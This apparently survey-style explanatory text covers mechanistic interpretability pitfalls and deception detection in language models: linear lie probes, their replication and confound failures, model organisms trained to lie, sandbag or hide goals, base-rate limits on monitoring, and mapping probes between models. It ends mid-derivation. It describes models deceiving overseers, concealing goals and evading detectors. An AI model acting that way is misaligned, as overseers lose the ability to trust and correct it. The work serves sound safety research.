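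Makelov and colleagues (2023) identified a less obvious problem with patching along a chosen direction or subspace. A toy network illustrates it. The network should output its input $x$, and it has three internal numbers. The first, $a$, equals $x$, but no later part of the network uses it. The second, $b$, is 0 for every input, although changing it would change the output. The third, $c$, also equals $x$. The output is $2b + c$, so in normal operation it depends on the input only through $c$.

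With an input of 1 the activation is (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 it is (5, 0, 5). A researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0) in the run on 1, replacing the activation's component along that direction with the component from the run on 5. This adds 2 to both $a$ and $b$. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

The patch works perfectly even though the direction does not involve $c$. The direction combines a number that carries the information but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but doesn't carry the information. Ablating the direction in the run on 1 also fails to expose the mistake, because it leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls to 0. Patching $a$ and $b$ separately does expose it, because neither patch changes the output on its own.

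*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute that followed. Makelov and colleagues had warned that such patches can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2024) defended a method that searches for directions to patch, arguing among other things that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. In the toy network, both sides have a point. Patching along (1, 1, 0) does control the output, but a monitor reading the same direction would get its information from $a$ and miss any change to $c$, which determines the output.

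### Scores that random networks can match

If a method finds meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing, its findings in a trained network need further checking. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on SAEs and automatic descriptions, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three kinds of untrained counterpart: one with the model's weights from before training, one with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one with the same kind of random weights but the trained embeddings. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation.

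They trained SAEs on each version, mostly with 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The AUROC of these judgements is the feature's interpretability score.

For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Standard measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar. But the randomised versions scored lower in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores can be used to distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

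Random weights scramble a word's embedding in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a feature for that word. In one randomised network, a feature was active on "small", and Llama described it as representing adjectives of size, although the network had learned nothing about size. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks may make their inputs sparser, which would help an SAE, and they found some support for this in toy models.

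Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised networks that the scores did not capture, by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract, while features in randomised networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The result is therefore compatible with SAEs learning something from trained models, but it shows that a high average score is weak evidence unless researchers also report the score for a randomised network.

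Later papers raise the same concern. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs beat random baselines, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to other methods. The second title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Probes, SAEs and even causal analyses have likewise produced plausible explanations of random networks. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that has an uncertainty and must outperform a stated alternative.

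### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Comparison with a random network can show that an explanation is an artefact, but not that it is the only explanation. Méloux and colleagues examined whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate circuit.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It could, for example, check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started from two candidate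 algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once lowered the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not lower it further. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

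Language models perform many tasks at once, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than a network trained on one logic gate. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple valid explanations to disappear at scale should show why. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

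The two XOR algorithms give the same output for all four possible inputs, so either one correctly predicts the network's normal behaviour. Language models have a practically unlimited number of possible inputs, so two explanations of a model's honesty could fit every tested prompt and still give different predictions for an untested one.

SAEs have a similar problem, because the features they learn depend partly on the random seed that sets their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared again under a different seed.

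The training objective helps explain this. Suppose an encoder $r$ turns an activation into features and a decoder $q$ turns the features back into an activation. For any invertible function $m$, the encoder $m^{-1} \circ r$ and the decoder $q \circ m$ give exactly the same reconstruction, because $m$ and $m^{-1}$ cancel. Their features may still be thorough mixtures of the original ones. The penalty on many active features rules out most of these alternatives, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can do about equally well.

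More varied data can narrow the choice. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. These autoencoders provably recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, but they cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. An easier precaution is to train an SAE several times and rely only on features that recur. A recurring feature can still be an artefact of the text, though, as the randomised networks show.

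### Axioms for validating an interpretation

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (ICML 2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues proposed a set of conditions that a full explanation of a network should meet. They treat the network as a chain of components, such as layers, and the explanation as a program with the same number of steps that works on readable symbols. One set of functions translates activations into symbols, much as a probe does, and another translates symbols back into activations.

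Four axioms compare the network with the program. Each must hold with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ on inputs from a stated distribution.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After the same number of steps from the start, the network's translated activations match the program's symbols |
| Component equivalence | Given the network's own translated activations, each single step of the program produces the right next symbols |
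| Prefix replaceability | Replacing everything up to a given step with the program leaves the network's final output unchanged |
| Component replaceability | Replacing any single component with the matching step of the program leaves the final output unchanged |

The equivalence axioms are about reading activations and the replaceability axioms are about intervening on them, so an explanation has to pass both correlational and interventional tests.

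Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on a logic problem. The input was a formula with ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and up to five variables. The model had to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfied every clause, and it was right 99.76% of the time. In their interpretation, the first layer parses the text into clauses and the second evaluates the formula under different assignments, of which there are at most 32. Prefix equivalence requires that the activations after the first layer translate into the right clauses. Prefix replaceability requires that the model still give the same answer when researchers replace those activations with ones that encode the interpretation's list of clauses.

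Checking each step separately is not enough, because errors add up. If each step is wrong on 2% of inputs, ten steps together could be wrong on up to 20%, and fifty steps could be wrong on all of them. Some well-known studies did not check the steps together, including Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a network that does modular addition.

The tests take little work. Researchers count violations on a test set, which needs no labels, and compute a confidence interval. For example, three violations in 1,000 inputs give an estimated error rate of 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%.

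Finding a program to test is much harder, and researchers have mostly managed it for small models trained on a single algorithmic task. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The axioms probably would not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues required a form of consistency for every neuron that is close to component equivalence, and tens of thousands of interpretations of one tiny network met that requirement.

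### The claim that neurons are already legible

Some of this ambiguity arises because researchers construct the units they study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they can mostly skip this step and study the model's own neurons.

Researchers moved away from studying individual neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In language models, he attributes much of the remaining confusion to neurons whose responses broaden during training. One detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

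A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.) He cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how far the audit goes into weak activations. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

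Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Heap and colleagues' results suggest caution about that figure, since a neuron that responds to a single word would pass the test easily. Activations simulated from the description alone repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, which is more convincing evidence because it concerns what neurons do.

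Other groups have also found neurons more useful than expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases.

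The evidence against the essay is partly about scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grows from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron were easy to label, nobody could read through that many to understand one token. Other evidence comes from AlexNet, an older image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, which are directions computed from the activations as a whole, explain AlexNet better than neurons do.

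If Cammarata is right, researchers will no longer have to worry that their units depend on a random seed. A trained model's neurons are fixed, so two teams that open the same model will find the same ones and can check each other's labels. They could still disagree about which neurons produce a behaviour, since all 85 circuits in the XOR network consisted of ordinary neurons. A label based on what activates a neuron is evidence only of association until someone intervenes.

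### Whether success on the task is enough

A probe can do well on the proxy tasks that Nanda and colleagues favour whether or not it identifies a unique cause. A pragmatist may therefore wonder why identifying one matters if the tool works.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the proxy but fail the goal. They list several methods that worked until conditions changed. Edits to a model's knowledge failed when researchers paraphrased the question, steering vectors were miscalibrated on unfamiliar prompts, and probes built on SAE features failed on data unlike their training set. They argue that researchers can use identifiability theory to determine in advance which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false.

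The degree of certainty required depends on the use. To edit a single fact, researchers need to isolate the element that represents it. For steering, finding the right subspace may be enough, and a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation that keeps the two classes separable. A deception monitor could therefore be sound even if nobody can show that it reads a unique deception feature.

The pragmatist can still reasonably reply that ordinary testing on new data revealed the failures on that list, and that identifiability guarantees rest on assumptions that may be just as hard to verify. Nobody knows, for instance, whether deception varies independently of every related concept in a given set of transcripts. But testing on new data helps only if the rival explanations predict different results on it. In the reviews example, a detector of film reviews would keep passing tests for positive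 sentiment until someone included a negative film review.

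## Turning a detected representation into a safety claim

Before relying on a probe that separates labelled lies from labelled honest replies, an overseer needs to know where to set the alarm threshold, whether the labels were right, whether the probe works on lies unlike those in its training data, and how common lies are in the traffic it will monitor. Research on deception detectors has run into problems with all four.

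### Apollo Research's deception probe

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to detect strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B, meaning cases where the model misleads someone to achieve something. The training data contained no real lies, as described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The Apollo team told the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then supplied the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They left out each statement's last five tokens, so most of the activations came from before the words that made it true or false. The team trained a logistic regression to identify which instruction the model had received.

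The team then tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that gets an inside tip. If it violates company policy by trading on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Other tests covered role-played characters with a reason to lie, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation). The probe's AUROCs were above 0.96. The team reported that the probe detected 96% of the deceptive replies in the role-play test when its threshold was set for 1% false positives on ordinary chat.

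Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the original paper and its released code. The original paper describes averaging the token scores in each reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it. The code instead sets the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies. When Cooney and colleagues followed the method as described, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

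The correction does not affect the AUROC, but a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deception at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

The Apollo probe also flagged some completely honest replies. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play, so they may partly detect that a model is doing something other than recalling facts.

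### What the probes respond to

Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with Apollo's instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset it scored 0.374, meaning it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, but training with Apollo's instructions did not produce a probe that separated them reliably. Some of the shortfall may be due to the smaller model, since the probe scored only 0.518 even on sandbagging, one of Apollo's own tests.

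Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no wording worked well on every dataset. The best all-round wording averaged 0.721. Picking the best wording for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because it relies on choosing after seeing the results. The researchers conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception worries it most and build a probe for that.

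A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. A close copy of Apollo's probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, so the probe could have been reacting to the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. A second Apollo probe, trained on short role-play scenarios, scored higher on this test, at 0.819.

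Another of their tests put truth and obedience in conflict. The model was told to use square brackets for its answer to a sum. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. The copy of Apollo's probe scored 0.170, apparently because it was tracking whether the model had followed the instruction.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including cases where the instructions required a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the character test and 1.000 on the obedience test. They designed the training data to remove the confusion that the obedience test checks for, so the perfect score is unsurprising and the character test was fairer. There are probably other confusions that nobody has found. On Gemma 4 31B, a different probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confusions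 but only 0.171 on the character test.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

All of these scores assume that the labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. Someone who knows the facts can easily identify a false statement. To call it a strategic lie, they must also know that the model believed it was false and said it for its effect on the listener.

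The cases below come from Smith and colleagues' paper. The same detector can look good or bad depending on how a researcher labels these cases.

| Case | Example | Knowing falsehood? | Strategic deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A model gets a recent event wrong because its training data ended earlier | No | No |
| Role-play | A model cast as a guard falsely assures the President that secret documents are safe | Disputed | Disputed |
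| Trained reflex | Researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice | Unclear | Probably not |
| Strategic lie | A model fails a test on purpose because it reasons that this will get it deployed | Yes | Yes |

The guard example comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which was designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. MASK would label the guard's assurance dishonest. But when Smith and colleagues gave the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model included stage directions about its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who would be likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. If the model was playing a role, as an actor does, it was not deceiving anyone, and a detector of strategic deception might be right not to flag the response. A benchmark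 that labels the response a lie would count this as a detector error.

Prompts can also change what a model believes, meaning whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was sincere.

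Researchers define lying differently. Von Klinski and colleagues count falsehoods a model tells in character as lies if they contradict what it says as a normal assistant, because users see the same misinformation either way. That definition is reasonable for a misinformation filter, but for a claim about scheming, it could fill the test set with cases that have little to do with scheming.

A model may state outright in its written reasoning that it intends to deceive, and researchers can use such statements to label some cases as deceptive. But if all their labels come from these statements, they cannot tell whether the detector also works on deception that the model doesn't write down. Detecting that unwritten deception is the main reason to read activations.

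### Results on Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to cover several kinds of lies told by open models. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other examples of deception and tested them on four Liars' Bench settings. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1 24B, using activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

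| Setting | What counts as a lie | Probe trained elsewhere | Probe trained on the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | A model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm Pressure, choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it can answer | 0.31 | 0.82 |
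| Harm Pressure, knowledge report | The model denies having hazardous knowledge that it has | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing, and changing the threshold cannot fix it. The problem is not limited to one model, since the original benchmark reported 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B in the same setting. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on a contest for lie detectors, also reports that each of the five linear probes it tested gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

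Wrong labels might explain part of the poor performance. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answers in the multiple-choice Harm Pressure setting for Llama 3.3 70B, and its verdicts differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. But random labelling errors would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they cannot explain a score as low as 0.13.

### Models trained to lie

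Researchers can get firmer labels by training a model to misbehave. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that it does not admit to when asked.

A model's training does not establish what it believes. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green could be lying, sincerely mistaken or responding automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

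The researchers then trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One organism "knows" that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine word endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows but should deny it, and then tells the user it doesn't know. The researchers discarded examples in which the written reasoning showed no sign of the belief.

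Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the underlying models were prompted to lie, but 0.52 on these trained organisms. A probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the lie. Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms, so its threshold, which was set on ordinary chat, contributed to its low accuracy.

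These organisms may not resemble a model that comes to lie through ordinary training. Cooney and colleagues made theirs by prompting a model to behave deceptively and then training it on the transcripts, so the resulting models may retain traces of prompted lying. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors uncovered a behaviour more easily when models had learned it from synthetic documents than when they had learned it from demonstrations.

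*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether probes detect lies that a model was not instructed to tell. A probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an overall AUROC of 0.98. Of the 2,928 deceptive replies in the test set, 122 came without any instruction to deceive, and the probe flagged 2% of those. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detection rate for uninstructed deception was 9%.

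The researchers do not take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the uninstructed lies were subtle. Most misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and some stated the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply. But uninstructed lies made up only 4% of the deceptive replies, so the overall score could be high while the probe missed nearly all of them.

### Stronger probes in late 2026

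Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results so far in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it makes them with strategic intent. In most of their 163,016 transcripts, someone asks the model whether its earlier answer was accurate, and the transcript shows whether the reply is false. Some of their probes combine activations from many tokens and six layers.

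The researchers tested the probes on agents told to carry out a hidden side task while doing an ordinary job. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task had begun than a monitor built on Kimi K3. They set the thresholds for that rate on the test data, so detection at the same rate could be lower on new traffic.

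The probes also worked in some cases where the text alone could not reveal a lie. Two model organisms denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. A probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight organisms, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues' project, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five, about 0.82 for two and 0.63 for one. The earlier failures were therefore partly due to the particular probes used.

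The organism with the lowest score had learned to underperform at mathematics. When its context included an example of it underperforming, the AUROC rose to 0.93, which suggests that without a reminder the model may not have represented its denial as false. A simpler test is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". This did about as well as the probe across the eight organisms, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908, so an auditor should run it first.

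### When deception is rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive conversations with a false-positive rate of 1%, and we run it on a million conversations, of which 100 are deceptive. It flags 95 of the 100 deceptive conversations and 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false positives. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged conversations, or about 0.94%, are deceptive.

In general, if a share $p$ of conversations is deceptive, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

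$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of the original. At the original rate, an overseer who punished or shut down a model at each alarm would nearly always be responding to a false alarm.

The detector is still useful for deciding what to review. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations would read about 10,000 instead of a million and find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. About one flagged conversation in 106 is deceptive, compared with one in 10,000 overall. Reviewers who cannot read all 10,000 can start with the highest-scoring ones.

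They can also run a slower check that takes more resources on the flagged cases. If this check had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90 deceptive conversations and 100 honest ones would remain flagged, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, since fiction about a liar could set off both.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues studied a training scheme that uses a detector this way, sending flagged replies to an expensive, reliable reviewer and the rest to a cheap one. But when they trained the detector on MASK and applied it to a different dataset, with a threshold that caught 99% of lies, the false-positive rate on the 8-billion-parameter model rose to roughly 50%.

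Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Sorting cases for review requires only that the weak hope be true. They consider the strong hope far out of reach for the methods they tested. Newer probes do not yet change that, since their results still vary widely from one model organism to another.

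### Why a quiet detector does not show that a model is honest

The detector in the example would raise about 10,000 false alarms if no conversations were deceptive, and about 10,094 alarms in total if 100 were. The total varies by chance by about 100 in either direction, so an overseer could not tell from the number of alarms whether there was any deception.

The absence of a flag is more informative when an auditor asks a model a direct question, but only if the detector would have caught the lie. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, the model denies it, and the detector doesn't flag the denial. If the detector catches 95% of such lies with 1% false positives, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If it catches 2%, as the Llama probe did with uninstructed lies, the probability falls only to 9.9%. Asking again doesn't help much if the detector misses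 that kind of lie every time. Nobody knows the detection rate for a capable model that is strategically hiding its goals, because researchers have no confirmed examples to test on, and a detector transferred from another model may catch even fewer lies.

A model may also not represent a false denial as a lie when it gives one. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free-tier users. When business customers asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with 2% false positives. When free users asked, it flagged 2% of the denials, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who tested only the free tier would have missed the model's promotion of Bird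 Labs to businesses.

A model can also conceal things without saying anything false. Researchers on Anthropic's alignment blog point out that a lie detector scores only assertions. It has nothing to flag if a model quietly leaves a security hole in some code and nobody asks about it. And a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

Cooney and colleagues sketch what a claim of absence would require. Their example is the claim that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal to copy itself out of its developer's control. The developer would estimate how often its detector misses a lie by running repeated contests in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to catch them. It would then have to argue that these models were at least as hard to catch as the real model would be if it lied, and that the detector works as well in deployment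 as in the contests.

The first of these arguments has a circularity problem that Smith and colleagues also describe. To prove that a model is lying, the team that builds it must show what the model really believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. The team can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose, and the estimated miss rate is little evidence of how often other lies would be missed.

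## How a probe or steering vector is carried from one model to another

Researchers who have no confirmed examples of a new model lying may try a lie detector built on an older model. They can't copy the detector's direction directly, because the two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions and their axes don't correspond. So they fit a map from the old model's activations (the source) to the new model's (the target) and use it to translate the direction.

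### Fitting a map

The process starts with ordinary text, which needs no labels. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, took 8,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles and ran each through both models, once in full and once cut off halfway. This gave 16,000 pairs of activations. They used 12,800 to fit the map between the models and the rest to check it. *PRISM* (2026), which studies models that call software tools, fits its map on harmless requests only, so a developer can do the same without having seen the new model misbehave.

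Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, so researchers can pair their activations token by token. Models from different families may split the same sentence into different tokens. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used only the activation at the last token of each text. Their texts were half-sentences cut between words, so the last token fell on the same word in every model.

Researchers also have to decide which layers to match. Sadeghi and Becker match them by relative depth, reading every model about 44% of the way through, at layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B. This method is simple but does not always work. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) tests it on a direction for refusal. For some pairs of models the transferred direction had almost no effect, while for another pair matching by relative depth beat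 the alternatives.

The last step is a regression. If $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ are the source's and target's activations on text $x$, researchers look for the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \|h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\|^2 + \alpha \|M\|_F^2$$

The first term penalises poor predictions and the second penalises large entries in $M$, a method called ridge regression. Without the penalty on large entries, the map could fit noise in the examples, because with Llama as the source, each number in the target's activation depends on 4,096 weights estimated from only 12,800 examples. Researchers choose the value of $\alpha$ that gives the best predictions on held-out text.

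Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps in both directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. On held-out Wikipedia sentences, these maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations. The predictions therefore left out a good part of what the target model computes, even on the kind of text used for fitting.

### Stitching two models together

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, train two maps at once. The map $T_\uparrow$ goes up from a smaller model A to a larger model B in the same family, and $T_\downarrow$ goes back down. For each token, the loss is

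$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} = {} & \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A),\, h_B) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B),\, h_A) \\
& + \alpha\, \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\, h_A) + \alpha\, \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\, h_B)
\end{aligned}
$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms penalise each map for predicting the other model's activations poorly. The last two penalise a round trip that doesn't return to its starting point, which pushes the maps to invert each other. (They can't do so perfectly, because squeezing a longer activation into a shorter one loses information.) In this loss $\alpha$ sets the weight of the inversion terms, and the team used 1.

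The maps between models were trained on activations from 180,000 web documents. A given layer of the smaller model was paired with the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

To test a pair of maps, the team stitched the models together. They ran text through the first part of one model, mapped the activations to the other model, and ran the rest of that model on them. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

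| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small | Small to large and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals. This is fair for GPT-2, where the small model followed by the large one does as well as the small model alone. It is less fair for Gemma, where the stitched model is clearly worse than either of its parts. Its loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing between about 27 equally likely tokens, compared with about 11 for a loss of 2.36.

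The Gemma row also shows why a good round trip is weak evidence. Mapping the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's space and back does almost no damage, yet the 9B model predicts poorly when it continues from the same mapped activations. The maps can preserve the information in an activation without putting it in a form the larger model can use.

### Carrying over a whole sparse autoencoder

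With both maps, researchers can apply the smaller model's SAE to the larger model. They map the larger model's activation into the smaller model's activation space, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back. Because each map is linear plus an offset, these three steps can be combined into a new SAE that works directly on the larger model.

Write activations as rows, so that $T_\downarrow(h) = hP_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$ and $T_\uparrow(h) = hP_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$. The original SAE computes its features as $\sigma(hW_e + b_e)$, where $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest ones, and rebuilds the activation by multiplying the features by $W_d$ and adding $b_d$. Putting the mapped activation into the encoder gives

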